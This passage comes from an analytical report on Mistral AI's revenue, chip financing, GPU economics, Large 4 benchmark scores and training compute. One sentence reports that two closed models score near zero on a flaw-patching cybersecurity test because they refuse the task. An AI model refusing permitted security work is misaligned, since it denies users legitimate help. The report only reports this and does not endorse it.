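If Mistral reaches its target of $1 billion a year, its revenue could cover the cost of the chips at its main French and Swedish sites, but not of those needed for the 200 MW of capacity it wants by the end of 2027. Equipment, space and electricity at the two sites would cost about $560 million a year, under ordinary assumptions about interest and rent. That is more than Mistral's revenue run rate in February 2026 and a little over half of its target for December.

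### From $20 million to a target of $1 billion

Mistral's run rate was about $20 million in early 2025. Later that year, before the September funding round, the Financial Times reported that annual sales had probably passed $100 million, according to The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth*. Mensch said revenue had tripled since the start of the year, but tripling $20 million gives only $60 million, so the two figures must measure different things or start from different months.

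Mistral reported €300 million (about $350 million) of annual recurring revenue in September 2025, according to Maddyness. This is the yearly value of the contracts and subscriptions a company expects to continue. It usually excludes one-off projects, and some companies include contracts that have not started yet. By February 2026 the run rate had passed $400 million.

Mistral earned much less than that in 2025. An April 2026 Forbes profile put its revenue for the year at $200 million, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral AI Reportedly Valued at $14B After $200M in 2025 Revenue* (2026). That figure has only one source, but it is consistent with the run-rate figures. If Mistral's run rate climbed steadily from $20 million in January 2025 to $350 million in September, then more slowly to $400 million in January 2026, its 2025 revenue would have been about $185 million.

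| Period | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $20 million | run rate |
| 2025, before September | more than $100 million | annual sales, press estimate |
| September 2025 | €300 million (about $350 million) | annual recurring revenue |
| All of 2025 | $200 million | revenue earned |
| February 2026 | more than $400 million | run rate |
| December 2026 | $80 million in the month | target |
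| End of 2026 | $1 billion | annual recurring revenue, target |

Most of the twentyfold growth therefore seems to have come before September 2025. From then until January 2026, revenue grew by perhaps 3% or 4% a month. To reach $80 million in December 2026, it would have to grow by about 8% a month throughout the year. The September figure may include contracts that had not yet brought in money, which would make the slowdown look worse than it was.

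Mistral appears not to have published a run rate since February. In September its finance chief, Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that the company was on course to meet its $1 billion target. Mensch told CNBC that he expected "to be beating" the target if trends held, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). He gave no new projection, as The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion in funding* pointed out. Both men spoke as Mistral announced its funding round, which gave them a reason to sound optimistic.

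Mistral had more than 100 large customers in February and more than 125 in September. For revenue to grow from $400 million to $1 billion with so few new customers, the average large customer must pay about twice as much, unless consumers or contracts for computing power make up the difference.

### What did Mensch mean by "a billion"?

The $1 billion target may not be a forecast of the year's revenue. In January 2026, a television interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Mensch whether he had a revenue goal for the year. He replied, "We should cross a billion by the end of the year", according to the transcript on Dailymotion. He named no currency and did not say whether he meant the whole year's revenue or the annualised rate in December.

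Mensch almost certainly meant an annual run rate of €1 billion. The news agency AFP took him to mean €1 billion of revenue during 2026, in a story that Climateer Invest republished as *French AI firm Mistral predicts revenue of €1 billion in 2026* (2026). Mistral was earning about $33 million a month in January. With steady growth, it would have needed about $210 million in December alone to earn €1 billion over the year. But in April it forecast monthly revenue of $80 million by the end of the year, as *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) also reports. That is an annual run rate of $960 million.

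If Mistral grows steadily and reaches the December target, its 2026 revenue will be about $640 million. That would be more than three times its 2025 revenue, but only slightly more than half of what AFP's report implied.

Tech Jacks Solutions makes the opposite mistake by treating Mistral's average monthly revenue in 2025 as its current rate. It divides the year's $200 million by twelve to get $16 million to $17 million, then concludes that Mistral must grow four or five times to reach $80 million a month. But Mistral was growing so quickly that its monthly revenue in January was already twice that average, so it needed to grow 2.4 times.

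Mistral could also meet its dollar target and still be well short of €1 billion, because €1 billion is $1.18 billion at February's exchange rate.

### Spending and losses

Mensch also said at Davos that Mistral would spend about a billion on capital expenditure in 2026, to put its own chips in the data centres it was renting. AFP reported this as about equal to revenue. It would match the run rate Mistral hopes to reach in December, but be at least one and a half times the revenue Mistral is likely to earn during the year. The French loan probably paid for much of it.

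Spending more than a year's revenue on equipment does not by itself mean a loss, because depreciation spreads the cost over several years. But Mistral was unprofitable in April and attributed this to the high cost of computing power, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Mensch said at Davos only that he could see profitability "down the road". Mistral does not appear to have published its losses or profit margins.

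Those margins depend partly on how Mistral earns its money. Mensch said that about a quarter of the business came from customers' wish to own and control their AI, and the rest from Mistral's ability to adapt models to their needs. Mistral sends its own engineers to do some of this work. daily.dev's *How France’s Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* compares this approach to that of the software company Palantir. Engineers are expensive, and a company that depends on them must keep hiring as it grows. But many customers run Mistral's models on their own machines, so Mistral doesn't have to buy GPUs to serve them. This leaves a larger share of their fees for research and loan payments.

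Around 40% of Mistral's revenue came from outside Europe in August 2026, according to *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026). The share was the same in February. Any of this revenue that is in dollars will help Mistral repay a loan that is mostly in dollars.

### The yearly bill

The $1.42 billion for Sweden comes to $284 million a year if spread evenly over five years. The $830 million French loan would cost about $208 million a year if Mistral repaid it in equal instalments over five years at 8% interest, or about $180 million a year over six. The interest rate and the term are assumptions.

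The two sums total $492 million a year, but they cover different things. The Swedish total may include rent, electricity and EcoDataCenter's construction costs, and spreading it over five years leaves out interest. The French sum is mostly for chips and includes interest. If Mistral later borrows to buy the chips for Borlänge, the loan payments will replace part of the $284 million instead of adding to it.

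Costing both sites the same way gives a better total. Suppose Mistral takes out a second loan, on the terms assumed for the French one, to buy about $805 million of Nvidia equipment for Borlänge at Huang's prices. The two loans would cost about $410 million a year. Rent at €1.5 million per megawatt and electricity at €50 per megawatt-hour, the prices assumed earlier for Borlänge, would add about $154 million a year for the 67 MW at the two sites.

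| Yearly cost | Amount | Share of $400 million revenue | Share of $1 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish project, spread over five years | $284 million | 71% | 28% |
| French loan, five years at 8% | $208 million | 52% | 21% |
| Equipment loans for both sites | $410 million | 102% | 41% |
| Equipment loans, rent and electricity for both sites | $564 million | 141% | 56% |

With $400 million of revenue, Mistral couldn't pay this bill even if it had no staff. With $1 billion, it would have about $436 million left for salaries, research, older equipment and the GPUs it still rents from cloud companies. It might still make a loss, but the money from its September funding round could cover that loss for several years. Mistral also won't face the full bill until the Swedish site opens in 2027, and its revenue may have grown further by then.

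The equipment for the 200 MW target would cost $4.6 billion to $6.1 billion at the lower published price. Borrowing all of it for five years at 8% would cost between $1.15 billion and $1.5 billion a year, more than Mistral's entire revenue target for 2026. Mistral would have to use a lot of its shareholders' money or find customers to pay for most of the new capacity. The Paypers reports that Mensch expects the capacity Mistral owns to roughly double over the next five years. That would be much easier to afford, but it is so far below the 1 GW target for 2030 that he was probably talking about only part of Mistral's capacity.

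### What does one GPU cost per hour?

The same calculation for a single GPU shows how much Mistral must earn from each chip. A $60,000 GPU costs $12,000 a year when the price is spread over five years. If the chip is in use for 80% of the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to $1.71 per hour of use. At 50%, it comes to $2.74.

Interest on a five-year loan at 8% raises the yearly cost to about $15,000. At 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, rented space would add about $3,900 a year and electricity about $1,100. The total is about $20,000, before staff and repairs.

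| Cost per hour of use | 80% use | 50% use |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price only | $1.71 | $2.74 |
| With interest, rent and electricity | $2.86 | $4.58 |

Prices for renting comparable chips vary widely. In 2025 CoreWeave's list price for the GB200, from the same Blackwell family as Mistral's GB300s, was $10.50 per GPU per hour. Few large customers pay list prices, and those who sign for several years pay far less. OpenAI's reported $300 billion contract with Oracle covers 4.5 GW over five years. At 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, that comes to about $3.35 per GPU per hour, including power and the building. This is a rough estimate of a 2025 contract price, but it is a better guide than CoreWeave's list price to what a customer such as Microsoft might pay Mistral.

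A GPU sold at $3.35 an hour for every hour of the year would bring in about $29,300. After the $20,000 cost, that would leave about $9,300 for staff, repairs and profit. Mistral would need to sell 68% of the hours to cover the $20,000, or 46% if it could charge $5 an hour.

### How the sums could go wrong

Idle chips are the most obvious danger, since Mistral must make its loan payments whether or not anyone uses them. Its plan to serve customers by day and train models at night reduces idle time, but a chip can be busy all the time and still lose money. If Mistral sells half of a GPU's hours at $3.35 each and uses the rest for training, the GPU earns about $14,700 a year. Mistral must cover the remaining $5,400 from elsewhere in the business, though that may be a cheap way to train a model.

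Rental prices could also fall. Some cloud companies charged around $8 an hour for an H100 in 2023, when the chips were new and scarce. By late 2025 many charged $2 to $3, and Amazon had cut its standard H100 price by 44% that June. A 44% cut would lower the $3.35 price to about $1.88. Even if Mistral sold every hour, each GPU would then earn about $3,600 a year less than it costs, or $50 million less for all 13,800 at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Fixed-price contracts protect Mistral from this until they end.

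If the chips became obsolete before Mistral repaid the loan, the company would owe money on equipment that earned very little. Three years into a five-year loan at 8%, it would still owe about $370 million of the original $830 million. Spreading the $60,000 over three years instead of five would also raise the purchase cost from $1.71 to $2.85 an hour at 80% use.

A late opening does similar damage. If payments on the French loan had already begun, Mistral would have to pay about $17 million for each month without customers. The chips would also be ageing, and a six-month delay would use up a tenth of a five-year life. For Borlänge, Mistral can limit the risk by ordering chips only when the building is nearly ready, though it could then lose its place in Nvidia's queue.

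### How long do GPUs stay valuable?

Companies disagree about how long their chips will last. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of its own to five and a half years. CoreWeave assumes six years, and Nebius, a rival cloud company based in the Netherlands, assumes four. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips have a useful life of only two to three years and that the big technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming longer lives.

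A longer assumed life raises reported profits, so the companies' own estimates warrant some caution. Burry also had a financial interest, because he had bet against Nvidia's shares.

GPUs usually become uneconomic well before they stop working. Once Mistral has paid for a chip, keeping it running costs only about $0.57 an hour for space and electricity, at the prices assumed above, so it is worth renting out at any higher price, even if newer chips are several times faster. The exception is when Mistral has customers waiting and no spare power, because an old chip then takes up electricity that a new one could use to do much more work.

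Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, stayed in demand over the year after Huang joked in March 2025 that "you couldn't give Hoppers away" once Blackwell chips were shipping in volume. In November 2025 CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that all the company's A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, were fully booked. He also said that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Intrator was defending his company's six-year assumption, but Amazon's prices support his case. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserving H200s, an improved version of the H100, by about 15%, even though Blackwell chips had been on sale for a year. The high prices Anthropic paid for short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026 suggest that capacity was still scarce.

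This helps Mistral's lenders, because an old chip that customers still pay to use is better security for a loan. But old chips hold their value because chips are scarce. Their prices would fall quickly if manufacturers caught up with demand or businesses bought less AI, and Mistral would probably be losing customers at the same time. Five years is a reasonable assumption for a chip bought in 2026, but I don't expect a careful bank to lend for longer unless a customer's contract backs the loan.

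### How far does renting to others help?

Renting out capacity helps a lot, and Mistral intends to do more of it. Mensch said in September that Mistral would spend part of the new money on computing power for outside customers, according to The Paypers.

The 13,800 GPUs covered by the French loan would each cost Mistral about $20,000 a year, including interest, rent and electricity, or about $277 million in total. If customers rented half of them and paid for every hour of the year, the hourly price would determine how much of that total they covered.

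| Rental price per hour | Yearly income from half the GPUs | Share of the cost of all 13,800 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $121 million | 44% |
| $3.35 | $202 million | 73% |
| $5.00 | $302 million | 109% |

At $3.35, the other 6,900 GPUs would cost Mistral about $75 million a year to use for its own research, a little over half their full cost. At $5, revenue from customers would cover the cost of all the GPUs and leave some money for staff. At $2, it wouldn't cover even the half that customers were using.

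Microsoft's contract could bring in $400 million a year, as much as Mistral's entire run rate in February, if it is worth $2 billion and runs for five years. But Mistral must first buy the Vera Rubin chips to serve it, and most of the income would go on paying for them. When a GPU rents for $3.35 an hour, equipment, space and electricity take about 68 cents of each dollar of rent, while a licence for a model that runs on the customer's own machines needs almost no hardware from Mistral. So the more of Mistral's growth comes from renting out GPUs, the less of each new dollar of revenue it will have left to develop its next model.

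## How close are Mistral's models to the best?

Mistral's best model is probably six to nine months behind the best closed models, which the public can't download. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on a widely used independent index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It also trails several Chinese open-weight models and the best American ones, though it does better against them at coding.

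Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters and can handle a million tokens of text and images at once, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). Like Mistral's earlier Mixtral, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 49 billion. These come from 4 of 128 groups called experts, plus one group that is always active. This cuts the arithmetic to about a twentieth but doesn't save memory, because the machines must still hold every parameter.

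### Independent scores

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the total. In the largest knowledge-work test, a model works through office projects with thousands of source files. The general category includes 3,000 factual questions and penalises made-up answers. The tests are mostly in English, so Large 4 gets little credit for its training in more than 160 languages.

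Large 4 scored 26 at its highest reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. In November, Artificial Analysis gave 44 to Meta's Muse Wonder and 65 to Claude Fable 5.2. All three scores come from version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index, which replaced the previous version on 27 October. Two minor revisions since then have not changed Large 4's score.

The table adds the leading open-weight models as of 22 November, from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of such models.

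| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | closed | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | open | 46 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta, US | closed | 44 |
| Hy4 | Tencent, China | open | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | open | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | open | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | open | 31 |
| **Mistral Large 4** | **Mistral, France** | **open** | **26** |
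| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI, US | open | 18 |

The category scores behind Large 4's total vary widely. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, calculated them as 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

When it launched the preview, Mistral described Large 4 as "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe". That was an exaggeration. On version 5 of the index the preview scored 25, level with Meta's Muse Spark Open, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). Inkling 2 Small was five points ahead of the finished model by late November. On 1 December Amazon released the weights of Ergo, now the best American open-weight model according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

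The preview had looked better on the previous version of the index, where it scored 38. Even then it trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Downing (2026) in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. When Artificial Analysis switched to version 5, twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points each, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

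Tests with secret questions or answers make up about 60% of the new version. The drop may have occurred because open-weight developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests, or because the new tests are harder in ways that happen to suit the closed models. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a buyer whose work is nothing like a public test should give more weight to the lower figure.

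### Mistral's own results

Mistral's published results focus on coding, and most of the comparisons are with other open-weight models. On DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, the preview scored 62%. In Mistral's chart, GLM-5.3 scored 61%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 57%, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max 51% and Beam 44%.

These figures depend heavily on the harness, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. In *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Franzen (2026) traced the rivals' figures to public sources but found that the test's own leaderboard, which uses each model's best published configuration, shows different results. A one-point lead over GLM-5.3 is too small to mean much in any case.

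Mistral then spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour approaches that work. Its model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out tasks by typing commands, rose from 28% to 41%, and the model used 30% fewer output tokens. Mistral compared the 41% with 40% for GLM-5.3, 31% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 21% for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

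The improvement over the preview is impressive for three weeks' work, but the lead over GLM-5.3 is negligible. Artificial Analysis runs the test as 66 tasks with three attempts at each, so one percentage point is about two of the 198 attempts. The extra training also seems to have had little effect outside coding. Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the Intelligence Index, so a gain of 13 points there would add 1.3 points to the total, but Large 4's total rose by only one point.

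Two of Mistral's coding figures also fit poorly with other measurements:

- Mistral reports 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. Combined with 41% on Terminal-Bench, using the index's weights, that would give a coding score of about 28. Raschka's figure, calculated from Artificial Analysis's results, is 18.9.
- The preview averaged 49.8% on the three tests in the Coding Agent Index, another Artificial Analysis measure. The improvement on Terminal-Bench should have raised this to about 54%, but the finished model scored 48%.

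Different harnesses or settings are the most likely reason for both. Customers will have their own setups too, so they probably won't reproduce Mistral's best results.

The blind comparisons by Surge AI, a company that hires people to judge AI output, are more convincing. Professional annotators rated code from five models on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. The Large 4 preview averaged 3.74, behind Claude Opus 5 (4.22) but ahead of GLM-5.3 (3.60), Kimi K3 (3.59) and the older GLM-5.2 (3.40). In a second round, graders saw the finished model's answers side by side with a rival's. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and to Kimi K3 on 64% of prompts, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 56%, and to Claude Opus 5.5 on only 22%.

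Mistral commissioned these comparisons and chose the rival models, but human graders can notice faults that automatic tests miss, such as code that works but is hard to maintain. The results support Mistral's claim to be competitive with Chinese open models at coding, but they also show a wide gap between Large 4 and a leading closed model.

Mistral also reports the highest score of any model, 82%, on a cybersecurity test that involves reproducing and patching a real software flaw. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task.

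### How many months behind?

The time since a closed model first reached the same level is a more intuitive measure than index points, because nobody can say what 39 points are worth to a bank or a factory.

Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to make this calculation for the leading open-weight models. The index puts models from different years on a single scale, even if they were tested differently. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with a score of 368.

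| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

Large 4 is probably further behind the best models than Ergo is. Ergo leads the American open-weight models, including Inkling 2 Small, which beat Large 4 by five points on the Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's level on about 9 June, so a closed model must have reached Large 4's level by then, at least six months before Raschka's comparison.

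An upper limit on the gap is harder to find. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the best open model in June 2026 was GLM-5.2, which matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Surge's annotators rated the Large 4 preview above GLM-5.2. If Large 4 is also better overall, closed models reached its level in about March at the earliest, so it was at most about nine months behind in December. But the annotators judged only code, so the gap could be larger.

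Most other estimates of the best open-weight models' lag are shorter. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mistral is therefore some way behind the best open-weight developers as well as the best closed ones.

The estimated gap can vary by months depending on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Open-weight models also fell in Artificial Analysis's index when it made more of the index private.

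The lag also grows every day until the developer releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. The calculation uses public release dates, but Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap between laboratories longer.

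A lag of six to nine months means that the leaders passed Mistral's current level six to nine months ago. Mistral could take more or less time than that to match Fable 5.2, and the leaders will have advanced further by then.

### What a task costs

A weaker model can still be the better purchase if it costs much less. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens the model reads and $2.10 per million it writes. Artificial Analysis combines such charges into one price, assuming that most of what a model reads is repeated text, which costs less. The figures below are from 22 November.

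| Open-weight model | Price per million tokens | Minutes per index task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $1.54 | 38.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | $0.90 | 30.1 |
| Hy4 | $0.45 | 14.1 |
| **Mistral Large 4** | **$0.40** | **20.0** |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.18 | 14.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small | $0.18 | 23.6 |

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. On the Coding Agent Index, Large 4 scored about the same as GLM-5.3 and used 47% fewer tokens per task. Its price per token is less than half that of GLM-5.3, so it would do the same work for roughly a quarter of the cost. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a tougher competitor. It scores seven points higher than Large 4 on the Intelligence Index, and Large 4 would have to use 55% fewer tokens to match it on cost.

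LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the preview's high running cost its biggest flaw. According to Nolan, each task cost over four times as much as it would have on open models with similar scores. Mistral has since halved the cost per index task, from $4.21 to $2.06. If the other models' costs are unchanged, Large 4 still costs about twice as much. Customers can also choose the medium reasoning setting, which costs $1.41 per task and scores 23.

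Whether Large 4 is a better purchase than a closed model depends on how much a failed attempt costs. Suppose Large 4 costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 41% of the time, as it does on Terminal-Bench. Each success then costs about $4.90. At that rate, a model that succeeds 61% of the time, like Mythos 5.1, would be worth up to about $3 per attempt. But if an employee must also spend $10 worth of time checking each attempt, the better model would be worth up to nearly $8. Large 4's price is therefore most attractive for work that it does almost as reliably as the leading models, or that software can check.

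### Has the gap narrowed since Large 3?

Large 4 is much better than its predecessor, but the evidence that Mistral has gained on the best closed models is mixed. Mistral (2025) announced Large 3 on 2 December 2025, with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. By March 2026, Large 3 had scored 23 on the Intelligence Index, according to an Artificial Analysis post republished in OKX's *Trending topics*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51 when that generation of the index began, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

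| Index version | Mistral's model | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4, early 2026 | Large 3: 23 | GPT-5.2: 51 | 28 |
| Version 4.3.2, October 2026 | Large 4 preview: 38 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 20 |
| Version 5, late October 2026 | Large 4 preview: 25 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 33 |
| Version 5, November 2026 | Large 4: 26 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 39 |

The tests became harder between the first two rows, so the narrower gap in the second may not mean that Mistral was catching up. Large 3's score later fell to 9, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*, and GPT-5.2 would presumably have lost points too. Large 3 has no score on version 5, so the last two rows can't show how far behind it would have been. But Mistral did lose ground in November, when Anthropic's new model raised the top score by seven points within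 weeks of Large 4's release.

Part of Large 4's improvement comes from reasoning, or working through a problem in writing before answering, which Large 3 did not do. In March, Mistral's Small 4 scored 27 in its reasoning mode, four points more than Large 3, with less than a fifth as many parameters. By adding reasoning, Mistral was catching up with developers that had sold reasoning models since before Large 3 came out, and it can't make the same gain again with its next model.

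## How far does less computing power hold a developer back?

A developer with about a tenth of its rivals' computing power can probably match their models, but most of a year later. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls so fast that a small amount is soon enough to do what once took much more. But the leaders use the same efficiency gains to train better models.

### What it took to train Large 4

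Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in Europe. Training took roughly two months, according to Franzen. With a few assumptions, the number of GPUs and the training time are enough to estimate the cost and the amount of computation used.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3,800 | Mistral |
| Training time | 60 days | Franzen's "roughly two months" |
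| GPU-hours | 5.5 million | 3,800 × 60 × 24 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $3 | assumption |
| **Cost** | **$16 million** | GPU-hours × price |
| Top speed of one GPU | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | assumption, checked below |
| Share of top speed achieved | 35% | assumption |
| **Arithmetic performed** | **about 2 × 10²⁵ operations** | GPU-seconds × speed × share |

Franzen puts the number of GPUs at 4,000, which would raise both totals by about 5%. The $3 price is close to the $2.86 an hour that a well-used GPU would cost Mistral under the assumptions used earlier for its yearly bill. At CoreWeave's 2025 list price of $10.50, the same hours would cost $57 million. At $3 an hour, the three weeks of reinforcement learning that followed the preview would add as much as $6 million if they used every GPU, bringing the total to about $22 million.

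The chip's speed can be checked against the previous generation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds With NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* reports a 2.5-fold speedup for Blackwell chips over that generation, which implies about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The match is reassuring but not conclusive, because faster memory and networking also speed up training. If Mistral trained partly with less precise numbers, which chips process faster, the true speed would be higher.

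The 35% is probably too high. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main part of training, and at 15% Large 4 would have taken only 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimate before rounding, 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, also implies an unusually large amount of training text. At six operations per parameter per token, it would be enough to train 49 billion active parameters on 58 trillion tokens, more than developers have usually reported using. The real total may be nearer 10²⁵ operations.

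Mistral trained its previous model, Large 3, on 3,000 H200s, which have the same top speed as H100s. The Large 4 cluster could therefore do about three times as much arithmetic per day. Mistral has not published how long it trained Large 3, so the total arithmetic used for the two models can't be compared.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. Large 4 falls between the two, and its training took about as many operations as outside researchers have estimated for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Nobody appears to have published a firm estimate for the leading models of late 2026.

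### If one run is so cheap, why do rivals spend billions?

The final training run accounts for only a small part of what a developer spends on research. Before that run, the developer tests ideas at small scale, generates training data, and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on computing power for research and development at three companies. The figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published before listing their shares in January 2026.

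| Developer | Period | Research computing | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |

The percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model and falls to about 12% without it. The estimates also measure spending rather than computing operations. GPUs sit idle more often during experiments, while developers wait for results or fix failed jobs, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

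Serving users takes another large share. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. In 2025 it split its computing power about evenly between inference and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The breakdown below assumes that final training runs took the same share of research computing as in 2024.

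| OpenAI's use of computing power | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research | about two thirds | about 45% |
| Final runs, including reinforcement learning | 7% | about 5% |
| Inference for users | about a quarter | about half |

Denain and Wu include reinforcement learning in the final runs, so they don't give a separate share for it. If Mistral's extra three weeks used the whole cluster, they would be about a quarter of Large 4's total GPU time but a much smaller share of the arithmetic. During reinforcement learning the model spends most of its time writing out attempts, which uses a GPU less efficiently than reading training text.

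So the $16 million is best compared with what OpenAI spends on final training runs, not with its whole budget. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half goes to research and a tenth of that half to final runs, those runs would cost $2.5 billion. Split evenly among three large models, that would be about $830 million each, nearly 40 times the $22 million estimated for Large 4.

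The same ratios give a rough estimate of Mistral's spending on research computing. If the $22 million spent on Large 4 was 10% to 23% of the total, Mistral spent about $100 million to $230 million, or more once its smaller models are included. Z.ai and MiniMax spent similar amounts a year or so earlier.

Even OpenAI has to ration its chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a hypothetical training run a hundred times larger than earlier ones, which would have used about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. Epoch AI researcher Josh You told Transformer this would be "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needs the chips to serve users and run experiments.

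### How a small developer can catch up

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They looked for the cheapest model at different dates that could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, the cheapest model that scored 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, the price was 0.04 cents per question.

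That figure measures what customers pay to run a finished model, though people often quote it as if it applied to training. For training, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. That estimate is very uncertain, with results ranging from no fall to a 50-fold fall. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

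Even the middle estimate, a sixfold fall in costs each year, would help a latecomer a great deal. Training runs that cost OpenAI $480 million in 2024 would cost about $13 million two years later, less than the estimated cost of Large 4.

Published methods explain some of the fall. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, several developers produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. Knowing that something works saves later developers from paying for many failed experiments.

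If followers can skip experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research budget on final runs. MiniMax spent 22.6%, which fits that prediction, but Z.ai spent 12.3%, close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu therefore call the evidence inconclusive.

Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, also cost less to train. If Large 4 used all of its parameters for every token, training it on the same text would have cost about $350 million. This comparison overstates the benefit, because a developer without the technique would have built a smaller model, but sparsity still lets Mistral train a far larger model than it could otherwise afford.

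Skill also matters a great deal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that particular developers' techniques change the computing power needed to reach the same capability by a factor of up to 61. A good small team could therefore beat a wasteful large one. Mistral's science team has grown from three researchers to about 300, according to Franzen.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes an earlier result by the same researchers that seems even more encouraging. They compared models trained on a fixed budget with models whose budgets grew exponentially. On some common measures, the two groups converged in the long run. But one of those measures was test scores that level off near a maximum. Two students who both score 99% on an easy exam may be far apart on a harder one. Similarly, this convergence doesn't mean the cheaper model can do everything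 the other can.

### What Chinese developers have achieved

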